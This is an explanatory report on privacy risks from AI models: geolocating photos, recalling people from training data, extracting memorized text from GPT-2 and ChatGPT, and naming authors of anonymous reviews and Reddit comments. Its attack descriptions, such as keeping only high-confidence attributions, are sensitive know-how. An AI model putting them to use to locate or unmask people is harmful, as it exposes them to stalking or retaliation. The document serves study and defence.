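Photos taken at private homes were harder to place than photos of people in public places. The share located to within 564 metres of the true position was about 11 percentage points lower.

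A stalker who already knows a victim's name needs only their location. Luo and colleagues describe a Japanese singer whose stalker found her home by studying the reflections in her eyes in a selfie. They made 46 photos in which the main clues were reflections, and o3's median error on them was 4.7 km. Across the models they tested, only 3.5% of guesses on such photos were within 564 metres of the true location, so the singer's case is still unusual.

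A single indoor photo may also be enough to locate a home. Police in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade use a tool called Raven for this, according to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026). The outdoor benchmarks are weak evidence of how often it works.

Several photos can reveal a routine, such as a gym on Tuesdays and a school gate at three. If a model places a quarter of someone's photos to within 1 km, an account with 20 outdoor photos would give an attacker about five locations on average. Posts usually show a time as well, which helps because Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) found models worse at working out a photo's date than its location. De Montjoye and colleagues needed only four places and times to single out most people in phone records. Even without such records, an attacker could use the routine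 to find the person at the gym.

### Hiding the clues

Photo files often contain metadata, including the GPS coordinates where someone took the picture. Removing it stops anyone from reading the location directly from the file, but the models in these tests inferred locations without it. False coordinates may not help either. In a trial that Willison describes, o3 detected that coordinates in suburban Bangkok did not match a scene from the coffee-growing Andes.

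Covering or cropping out a revealing detail can make a model's guess less precise. When Luo and colleagues hid a distinctive steel cross on a church in Suzhou, o3 could no longer name the church but still got the city right. In other photos, the remaining clues were enough for an accurate guess. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) also reports that hiding the text in 120 Korean street scenes reduced accuracy for all seven models, especially accuracy to within 100 metres and 1 km.

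Blurring location clues by hand gave partial protection in a small test by Luo and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed half of the photos within 564 metres of where they were taken before the blurring, and a quarter afterwards.

Random noise had less predictable effects. At a moderate level it made o3 misread street names and guess wrongly, but heavier noise sometimes improved the guess, apparently because the model stopped relying on the text and used other clues. Landmarks remained recognisable even at the highest noise level. Noise designed to cause model errors worked better on five photos, but it also stopped models from answering harmless questions, such as what a road sign said.

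Shi and colleagues propose planting false clues instead of only removing real ones. Their method, GeoShift, picks another place with a similar climate and landscape, then changes about three small details, such as a sign, to suggest that place. They compared it with other defences against their own attack, using GPT-5-mini:

| Defence | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
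| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing clues | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| General editing by an image model | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing clues barely reduced city-level accuracy, probably because the plants, light and buildings were still there. GeoShift reduced it much more because those same features also fitted the false location. Attackers who asked for several candidate places, or told the model to ignore conflicting clues, recovered some of the lost accuracy but not most of it.

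Editing a photo to hide where it was taken makes it inaccurate, which may not matter for a holiday selfie but rules the method out for news or evidence. The strongest version also sends the original picture and its real location to a commercial model. Another version plans the changes on the user's own computer but still uses an online image editor, and 5.5% of the photos it edited could still be located to within 1 km. Neither version protects someone whose friend posts an unedited picture from the same afternoon.

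## Recalling people from training data

A model can use general knowledge to link a comment to Melbourne or a photograph to Austin, even when the person involved doesn't appear in its training data. But some people do appear in that data, and a model may contain information about them before an attacker supplies any clues.

Suppose one web page in the training data reads: "Ana Costa is a veterinary nurse in Durham who grew up in Portugal and sings in a choir." (The page and the person are invented.) A model trained on it might be able to do any of these things:

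- repeat the sentence word for word after seeing its opening
- state a fact about a named person, such as Ana Costa's job
- produce a name from a description, such as "a veterinary nurse in Durham who grew up in Portugal".

A model re-identifies someone only when it produces their name. It may correctly state Ana Costa's job when given her name but fail to name her from a description, so evidence of one ability doesn't establish the others, though people often treat it as if it does.

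### Getting training text back out

Early research studied word-for-word repetition. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2 and found that it had memorized some unusual passages. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Many researchers expected such a model to memorize very little because, on average, it predicted unfamiliar text almost as well as its training text.

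"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes an attack on GPT-2. The researchers generated a large amount of text with the model and looked for passages to which it assigned a much higher probability than a second model did. Both models assign a high probability to common phrases, but only a model that has memorized a stranger's phone number should assign a high probability to it. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates, 100 from each of 18 versions of the attack, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that more than 600 were exact copies of training text. In the most successful version, 67% of the candidates were exact copies.

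GPT-2 had copied a third of the passages checked, but these were the most suspicious ones, so that rate does not apply to everything it wrote. The attacker also could not choose whose details came out. Still, some of the memorized text appeared in only one document, and one passage contained a person's full name, postal address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number. The person had put those details online so people could contact them about a software project, and did not intend a language model to repeat them in other conversations.

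In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas and colleagues focused on personal data, studying versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on court cases, health texts and e-mails. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, published the same year, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, so training the model to behave as an assistant had not removed such text.

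Counting exact copies underestimates memorization. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that models can change a memorized passage slightly and keep its content. A filter that blocks only exact copies would let through a reworded sentence with the same home address.

### From a description to a name

Most language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. The sentence about Ana Costa therefore trains a model to continue from her name to her job, but not from her job to her name.

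Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that this can severely limit a model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

| Order in training | Correct description when given the name | Correct name when given the description |
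| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

After training on sentences that put a person's name before their description, the model was given the description and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name, so asking for its ten best guesses would not have helped an attacker. Larger models and more training examples did not improve the result. But models could easily work out the name from the description when the fact was in the prompt, so this limitation no longer applies once an attacker pastes in a relevant web page or lets the model search for one.

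The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. With ten tries at each question, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. The result also shows that the reversal curse does not always protect the more private person. Articles about a film star may name the star's mother, so a model can easily get from "the mother of this actor" to a lesser-known person's name.

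Later work supports the word-order explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models trained on facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in both directions, and that the failures did not come from misunderstanding how the relations reverse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversed questions by also training models on backwards text with names kept intact.

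Golovneva and colleagues point out that even training on the entire internet would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare. A celebrity's life story appears in so many sentences that some of them put the description before the name, but the one page about Ana Costa gives the two in only one order.

Current models are less affected. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the original text leading up to it. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in their original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced that gap from 9 points to 2.

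Most models also did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could choose from a list of answers. This suggests that a model could be more useful to someone who already has a short list of suspects than to someone who only asks who fits a description. However, the test also included facts that were not about people, and each question had only three wrong answers.

### Who is most likely to be remembered

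*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reviews evidence that models memorize more when they train on the same data more times, and much less when developers remove duplicate documents before training. GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times, which may help explain how it could memorize text from a single page.

Repeated copies of one passage mainly help a model reproduce that passage. Learning facts about a person probably depends more on seeing them in many different documents, with varied wording and order. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents were relevant to the question.

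The usual explanation was that models had failed to store rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the best recent models had stored most of the rare facts in their test but had trouble retrieving them. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled without reasoning | Stored facts recalled with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
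| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The 94.5% figure does not show that Gemini has stored that share of the web's information about private people. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is on a site that developers are likely to favour when they choose training data. Someone who appears once in a choir's newsletter is far more obscure than the subject of such a page.

Larger models also memorize more. In the same study, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for a version 27 times its size. Carlini and colleagues had already found that larger versions of GPT-2 leaked more training text. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 individuals and found that memorization rose with both model size and the person's web presence.

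### What models associate with ordinary names

The largest of these tests on private individuals is an audit in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026). In the audit, 303 people from 19 EU countries checked what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, associated with their full names. They chose from 50 features, such as eye colour and place of birth, and said whether the model's answers were right.

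GPT-4o's top guess was correct 45% of the time. It did best on sex or gender (94.4%), sexual orientation (82.9%), native language (77.8%) and eye colour (74.3%), and worst on height, date of birth and weight.

Most of this success does not require memory of the person. A first name usually reveals someone's sex, a surname often suggests a language, and most people are heterosexual. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background, and 28.4% among those who thought it didn't.

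Staufer and Morehouse doubt that GPT-4o was just guessing the most common answer, because it also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But their method gave the model a hint. Participants had to enter the true answer, and the tool sent its first two letters to GPT-4o as the start of a word to complete, along with 20 random pairs of letters. "Bl" suggests blue eyes whoever the person is. Every random pair contained a vowel, so "bl" and "br" could come only from the true answer.

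There is some evidence that GPT-4o recalled details rather than guessing them. It was right about 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% of the others. This gap could partly reflect which details people put online, since a native language is easier to guess than a weight. GPT-4o was also less accurate for rare names (45.6%) than for common ones (50.0%). Rare names point to fewer people, so it should have done better with them if it often remembered individuals.

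The results for public figures are much clearer. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial models' answers about the religion, party membership and sexual orientation of 100 well-known people often had a precision above 80%.

### Why models invent details

A model asked to complete a sentence about someone has to produce a word even if it has learned nothing about that person. If it has learned only a weak association with the name, it may produce a word that is common for similar names or in similar sentences.

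Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 100 invented names that they had checked against real people. The models were generally less confident about these names than about celebrities, but they still gave some stock answers with high confidence. Many repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked about handedness, perhaps because writers seldom mention which hand a person uses unless it is unusual. For phone numbers, they often gave "+1", the American country code. Only Ministral 8B, a small open model, had almost no confidence in its answers about the invented people.

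A model can also correctly link a person to an event but get the person's role wrong. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. His name had probably appeared in many articles about those crimes. Namesakes cause similar mistakes, because a model may combine facts about several people called Ana Costa.

More reasoning is unlikely to help models recall people with little written about them. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models designed for reasoning used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

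### Telling recall from inference

A correct answer does not show how the model produced it, because different processes can lead to exactly the same words. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues note that the model may have memorized a record, inferred the fact from clues in the prompt, combined indirect identifiers from its training data, or guessed what is true of most people.

The type of fact gives some evidence of whether a model recalled it or guessed it. A random guess at a full date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right, so if a model gives the right date without any hints, the date was almost certainly in its training data.

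For facts that are easier to guess, Staufer compares the model's probabilities for different names. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 1% after "This person's occupation is" and 8% after "Ana Costa's occupation is". The name makes the answer eight times as probable, a gain of 3 bits. But if similar invented names, such as Anna Casta, raise the probability to 6%, most of the gain comes from the sex or nationality the name suggests. Subtracting the gain from the invented names leaves log₂(8/6), or about 0.4 bits, as evidence that the model contains information about Ana Costa herself.

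Another method is to give a model a false profile of a famous person. If it answers with the real facts instead of those in the text, it is relying on memory. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) uses this method, along with control names that do not belong to anyone notable.

Researchers can search a model's training data when the developer has published it. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) did this to find people who appeared in it rarely or never, treating a name as unseen if it appeared fewer than 100 times. That threshold is too high for a privacy test, since Carlini and colleagues recovered personal details that had appeared in only one training document. Counting names also doesn't distinguish between people who share a name.

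The training data of most commercial models is secret, so researchers need test material that could not have been in it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) used 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of their writers had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time without web search. It could not have memorized the reviews, so it must have connected them with what it had learned about the reviewers from other text. The models' stated familiarity with a writer also predicted whether they would identify that writer.

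The same team used texts published after a model's training ended, so the model could not have memorized them. It could still have memorized older material by or about the same person. For example, a new interview may repeat a story that the person has told in earlier ones.

Switching off web search shows whether a model needs to look a person up. Wen and Li also recorded when each name first appeared during a search. In some cases, Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, searched for the right name before any result contained it. When Wen and Li repeated those cases without search, 81% of the answers were still correct, compared with 25% in cases where the name had first appeared in a search result. Even a correct answer without search can involve inference, because the model may recall several people in a profession and work out which of them fits.

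### How much memorization matters

Mireshghallah and Li argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) that the field has paid too much attention to memorization, which they count as only one of five ways language models expose people. Companies can also leak or misuse chats, agents can pass on private data, and models can infer unstated facts or gather scattered public ones. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. A pet's name can be sensitive because websites sometimes ask for it when a user has forgotten a password.

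A review of 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 found that 92% were about either memorization or cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% covered data leaks by agents, the inference of personal details, or the gathering of public facts. Because the 92% combines two subjects, it doesn't show how much attention memorization alone received. A count of papers also doesn't measure how many people each problem harms.

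Their main argument is still persuasive for word-for-word copying, because Carlini and colleagues recovered text that was already on the public web. They also could not choose whose text they recovered, whereas inference and web search can target a particular person.

Models can also identify people through recall that doesn't involve copying training text. In Wen and Li's tests, three open models without search named the subjects of 15–28% of the interview transcripts. Blocking search would still leave two of them with about half of their successful identifications. These models went from a description to a name, so the reversal curse now gives only partial protection. The subjects had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, which probably made them much easier to recall than most people.

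Search is therefore probably a greater danger than recall to someone like Ana Costa, who has one page about her. For people with a large public record, recall adds a risk beyond those of search, because taking a page offline does not remove what existing models have learned from it.

Training on private conversations could expose people who have no public record. Mireshghallah and Li report that by late 2025, all the major chatbot providers they reviewed used consumers' chats for training unless users opted out. A chat may contain a friend's diagnosis or a colleague's address, but the friend or colleague has no opt-out setting. The audits of GPT-4o did not test whether models repeat such details.

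## Naming the author of an anonymous text

Even when a text contains no personal details, its wording can be used to identify the writer. This is called authorship attribution, and it used to require samples of each suspect's writing. The best language models can now do it from a single text, but mostly for writers they learned enough about in training.

### Counting common words

Stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, relies mainly on function words such as "the", "but" and "which". Everyone needs these words whatever the subject, and few people notice how often they use each one. In 1964 the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used this method on the Federalist Papers, a set of essays defending the proposed American constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. In the other essays, Hamilton used "upon" about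 three times per thousand words, while Madison hardly ever used it. The disputed essays were much closer to Madison's in their use of this and other words.

Burrows' Delta, a measure from 2002, turns such comparisons into a single distance. For each word, it takes the difference between two writers' rates and divides it by the standard deviation, which is how much the rate typically varies between texts. Without this step, very common words would swamp the rest. The distance is the average over all the words. The rates in this example are invented and count uses per thousand words:

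| Word | Standard deviation | Anonymous text | Writer A | Writer B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 10 | 45 | 48 | 60 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| but | 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| which | 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Writer A is the better match. Real comparisons count far more words. Desai and colleagues counted 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length when they used Delta to compare the styles of AI models. The method works poorly on short texts. If somebody uses "which" three times per thousand words, a 200-word comment will usually contain it once or not at all.

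Delta always finds a nearest candidate, even if the real writer is not on the list. It suits an investigator who has five suspects and writing samples from each. Someone with only the anonymous text would need samples from an enormous number of people.

*On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan et al., 2012) tested whether writing style could be used to match anonymous posts to their authors' blogs among 100,000 candidates. The program ranked the right blog first in just over 20% of cases and among the top 20 in about 35%, while a random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. When the program could abstain, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, but its recall fell by about half. So stylometry could already sometimes identify an author among many candidates in 2012, provided that somebody had collected writing by all of them.

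### Asking a model who wrote it

Desai and colleagues gave language models one text at a time and asked for the author's name, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. The models had no other writing samples, candidate list or web search, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. An attacker using this method therefore needs neither suspects nor samples, but can identify only writers the model learned about in training, whereas an investigator using stylometry can collect samples from anybody.

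A model can also use the content of a text, which function-word counts ignore. In one signed review for *Nature Sustainability*, the reviewer mentioned being primarily a wellbeing researcher. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person, and its explanation combined that remark with the reviewer's specialist view of how income relates to happiness over the long run, British spelling, and slightly non-native syntax. These clues narrow the candidates in the same way as those about the veterinary nurse from Portugal, but they are mostly professional opinions and writing habits.

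The team tested 18,677 texts from six collections. The largest held 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had been one of the conference's programme chairs, ran those tests himself so the rest of the team never saw the reviews. Six researchers contributed 398 of their own confidential reviews as a second collection. The other four were signed reviews from 47 journals, papers on language processing, fiction, and Reddit comments, all of which appeared publicly after the models' main training data ended.

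These are the percentages of texts for which each model named the right person or, on Reddit, the right username:

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Contributed reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Signed journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
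| Papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

In the ICML scores, a name counts as correct even if it is written slightly differently. Fable 5.2 would score 50.1% if exact matches were required. For papers, a model only had to name one co-author.

The detector Pangram labelled 770 of the signed journal reviews as written by AI, and including them makes the reviewers look harder to identify than they were. When the team left those reviews out, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers, and 78% of those reviewing for journals in the Nature family, which tend to choose prominent experts.

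The ICML result is the strongest evidence here that models can identify people from confidential writing. But machine learning researchers are unusually easy to identify because they publish a lot and most of it is freely available online. Some of the reviewers may also have revealed their identities by recommending their own papers. Desai and colleagues did not measure how often this happened because their ethics approval did not cover further experiments on the ICML reviews.

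Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. Some of this gap may be due to fame, if magazines give more space to established writers. Among the contributed reviews, the model identified the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter texts in which a senior reviewer sums up the other reviews.

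### What a Reddit username gives away

On Reddit, accuracy depended heavily on the forum. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 79% of comments in r/cpp, a forum about the programming language C++, and for 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI developers may include more programming forums in training data because these forums help models learn to code.

Activity mattered even more. The team counted each account's posts and comments in the same forum from June 2025 to May 2026:

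| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Correct username (Fable 5.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 68.9% |

The overall figure of 31% is a share of comments, so it gives more weight to the most active users. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

Reddit already shows the username beside a comment, so a model that names it reveals nothing secret. The method becomes dangerous when somebody posts from a second account or on another site and a model names the account they usually use. Desai and colleagues did not test this case. They used only comments of at least 200 words from people's established accounts, in forums where most of those people were already active, and left out comments that disclosed something sensitive.

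Someone who opens a second account to ask about an illness is writing about a new subject in a different forum, often briefly, so most of the clues that identify a regular in r/cpp would be missing. The 31% figure is therefore probably too high for the people who most need a second account to stay separate, though only testing would show by how much.

### Writers the model doesn't know

To find out which people a model could identify, the team asked it to rate its familiarity with each name or username from 0 to 3, without showing it the text. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Across the other collections, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the writer for 1–4% of texts by people they rated 0 and about 60% of texts by people they rated 3.

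These ratings predicted success better than outward signs of prominence. In random pairs of Reddit accounts where Opus 5.5 identified one and not the other, it rated the identified account as more familiar about 89% of the time, while the identified account was the more active one only 78% of the time. Among ICML reviewers, paper and citation counts were only weakly related to how often Fable 5.2 identified someone, so a researcher can't judge the risk of being identified very well from a publication list.

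Fable 5.2 also recognised fiction more often when the author was better known, as measured by public ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. It recognised every story by the 24 authors with more than 10,000 ratings, compared with 4% of stories by authors with no Goodreads profile.

So the danger is mainly to people who have already published a lot under a name or a lasting username. The paper's title, *Frontier models need only one text*, is true of them but misleading about most other people. If a patient writes one anonymous complaint about a hospital and has otherwise written only private messages, the model has nothing to compare the complaint with. Being written about doesn't expose a person in the same way either. A model could learn Ana Costa's job and hobby from the one web page about her, but not how she writes.

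The near-zero figures for unfamiliar writers come from tests in which the model could neither search the web nor read samples of the writers' work. A complaint that mentions a ward, a date and a rare operation may still identify the patient to someone who looks those details up. An employer with e-mails from every member of staff can compare them with an anonymous text, using stylometry or a model, even if the model has no prior information about any of the staff.

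More reasoning also helps models identify less familiar authors. The team tested 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed about 90% of comments from accounts it rated as very familiar, whatever the setting. For accounts it rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from about 8% at the lowest setting to around 40% at the highest, though the size of this gain is uncertain because there were only 19 such accounts. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was zero at every setting except the highest, where it reached 8%.

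The method also works on more texts as new models come out. Fable 5.2 was released less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments. It ran at a higher effort setting, but this explains little of the difference, because Opus 5.5 hardly improved when the team raised its setting to match. A writer whom no model recognises today has some protection, but can't count on it for a text that will stay online for ten years.

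### Style, subject and citations

Desai and colleagues ran several tests to separate a writer's style from what the text is about. The easiest clue was a reviewer's reference to their own work, which appeared in only 106 of the 1,559 signed journal reviews (7%). The team had removed the reviewer's name from the rest of the text, but some of these references included it. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who referred to their own work and 17% of the others. Reviews with such references produced about a quarter of its correct answers.

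A paper's topic alone was often enough to identify one of its co-authors. The team took 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled as human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name one senior and one early-career researcher for each. An answer counted as correct if either person was a co-author.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | At least one co-author named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five topic keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
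| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Desai and colleagues conclude that a topic alone is not enough to name a paper's authors. The 12% figure supports this if "topic" means five keywords. But the title and abstract produced more than two thirds of the successes, even though the team asked only who works in the area. The rest of the gain may not have come from style, because the full text also contained citations, methods and results. The sample of 34 papers is too small to measure the differences precisely.

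Reviews gave the opposite result. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 28% of the time when it read the review, but 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. This makes sense, because hundreds of people might be qualified to review a paper, while its authors have probably written similar papers before.

An argument or a favourite reference may identify an author as much as a turn of phrase does. In the ICML tests, Fable 5.2 was more often right when its explanation focused on technical reasoning or earlier research, and more often wrong when it focused on the layout of the review. An attacker can therefore use the explanation as another sign of whether to believe the answer.

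### How far an attacker can trust an answer

Fable 5.2's stated confidence is badly calibrated but still useful for telling which of its answers are right. Across the public texts, its confidence averaged 17% and its accuracy was 27%. Answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time.

Those more confident answers made up a quarter of the total, and 87% of them were correct. They named the right author for about 22% of all the texts, which is about 80% of the 27% that Fable 5.2 got right. An attacker could therefore keep only these answers and lose just a fifth of the correct names. Only about 7% of the discarded answers would be right.

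| Model | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Share of those that were right | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25.0% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.1% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.7% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

The last column shows a share of all answers. DeepSeek's confidence is a nearly useless guide to whether it is right, because it was confident about most texts and wrong about almost all of them. An attacker who assumed that "25%" meant the same thing for every model would accuse many innocent people.

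The 87% also depends on who wrote the texts, which came from a mixture of academics, published authors and active forum users. The figure would probably be lower in a collection where hardly any of the writers appeared in the model's training data. Even at 87%, about one in eight of the people named did not write the text attributed to them.

Repeating the question gives a second check on the model's answer. The team ran Fable 5.2 five times on 1,240 Reddit comments, and its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It gave the same username all five times for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct. For writers it recognized poorly, it tended to give a different wrong name on each run.

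Neither check would detect a deliberate fake. The same team asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked it who had written each comment. Of the 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, it named 74 from at least one imitation. It named none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified from real comments. No people judged the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader. But someone who wanted to frame a well-known forum user could produce text that a model attributes to that person, which is a good reason not to treat a model's attribution as proof.

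### Rewriting a text with AI

The obvious disguise is to have a model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. It rewrote each text twice, and Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author. These are the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over the two versions:

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
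| Contributed reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting helped most with the contributed reviews, where it prevented more than half of the identifications. This suggests that wording had been an important clue to who wrote them. Rewriting made little difference to papers, whose authors can be recognised by subject and methods.

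Rewriting a story gave the least protection to writers the model knew well. Opus 5.5 rated the writers of 34 stories as very familiar. It recognised 32 of these stories before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Rewriting changes the sentences but not the plot, which may be just as typical of the writer as the wording.

Rewriting may protect an author less than the table suggests, because the team did not try Fable 5.2, their strongest model, on the rewritten texts. However, the rewriting model was instructed to keep the content. A person might get more protection by also removing a favourite citation or an unusual opinion, though they would lose some of what they wanted to say.

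Texts that Pangram labelled as written by AI were much harder to attribute than rewritten ones. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of AI-labelled journal reviews and 45% of human-labelled ones. A review that a model wrote from scratch may contain few of the reviewer's own ideas, which leaves little to identify the reviewer by. Reviewers who use models this way may also be less well known, which would exaggerate the difference.

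### Studies with weaker results

Several other studies found models less able to name authors. Desai and colleagues cite two from 2025, one by Adewumi and colleagues and one by Hicke and Mimno, in which models recognised famous authors from their writing but struggled with less popular ones. Newer models can recognise far less famous people, down to those known only on one programming forum, but they still do better with better-known authors.

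Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, first asked models to name each paper's likely authors from its title and abstract, without a list of candidates. The answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse, and models often suggested people who were not in the dataset. The researchers therefore gave the models five plausible candidates for each paper and asked how likely each one was to be an author.

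Researchers add candidates to a "suspect set", starting with the most likely, until the model's combined confidence in them reaches a chosen threshold. If a model gives five candidates 50%, 25%, 15%, 6% and 4%, and the threshold is 80%, the suspect set contains the first three. The researchers then check whether the true author is in the set. This measures how far a model can shorten a list of candidates, which is useful to someone who already has one. It is much easier than naming a stranger, because even a random guess among five people is right 20% of the time.

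These results are lower than the 53% that Opus 5.5 achieved from titles and abstracts, but its test was easier. It could give two names, any co-author counted, and all the papers came from one field in which it is strong. Opus 5.5 may also be a better model than those Gloire and Mitra used.

Other researchers have given a model the tools of classical stylometry. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that identifies the writers of news articles in two situations. In a targeted attack, the attacker already suspects one or more writers, and the agent decides which articles they wrote. Half of the test articles come from unrelated writers, so the agent can't succeed by always naming a suspect. When the attacker has no suspects, the agent searches for candidates, compares their writing with the article, and returns a ranked shortlist.

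The targeted attack is more relevant to people who publish little. For example, a manager who wants to know which of six employees spoke to a newspaper doesn't need a model that can recognise their writing unaided.

### What this means for blind peer review

Academic journals and conferences often use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. This is meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous names, and it lets them criticise powerful colleagues without fear of retaliation.

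Authors' anonymity in peer review was already weak before chatbots. According to Desai and colleagues, Hill and Provost identified authors 40–45% of the time in 2003 from their citations alone, and later systems reached 73% using the text and references. Somebody had to build those systems, and they chose among known candidates. A reviewer can now paste a submission into a chatbot. Many authors also post their papers online before review ends, in which case a web search is enough to identify them.

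The change is larger for reviewers. If a paper in the ICML collection had four reviews, Fable 5.2 would on average name the writers of about two. A rejected author could do this in a few minutes, and the models rarely refused when the researchers asked them through the developers' APIs. The author could also check the answers against the reviewer lists that many conferences publish, which the models did not have in this test.

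The reviewers with the most to fear from retaliation are usually junior, and junior reviewers are harder to identify. In the contributed reviews, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior reviewers on 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four on 23%. Argon did so on 71% and 14%. The comparison includes only six people, so the exact size of the gap means little, but its direction fits the results on familiarity.

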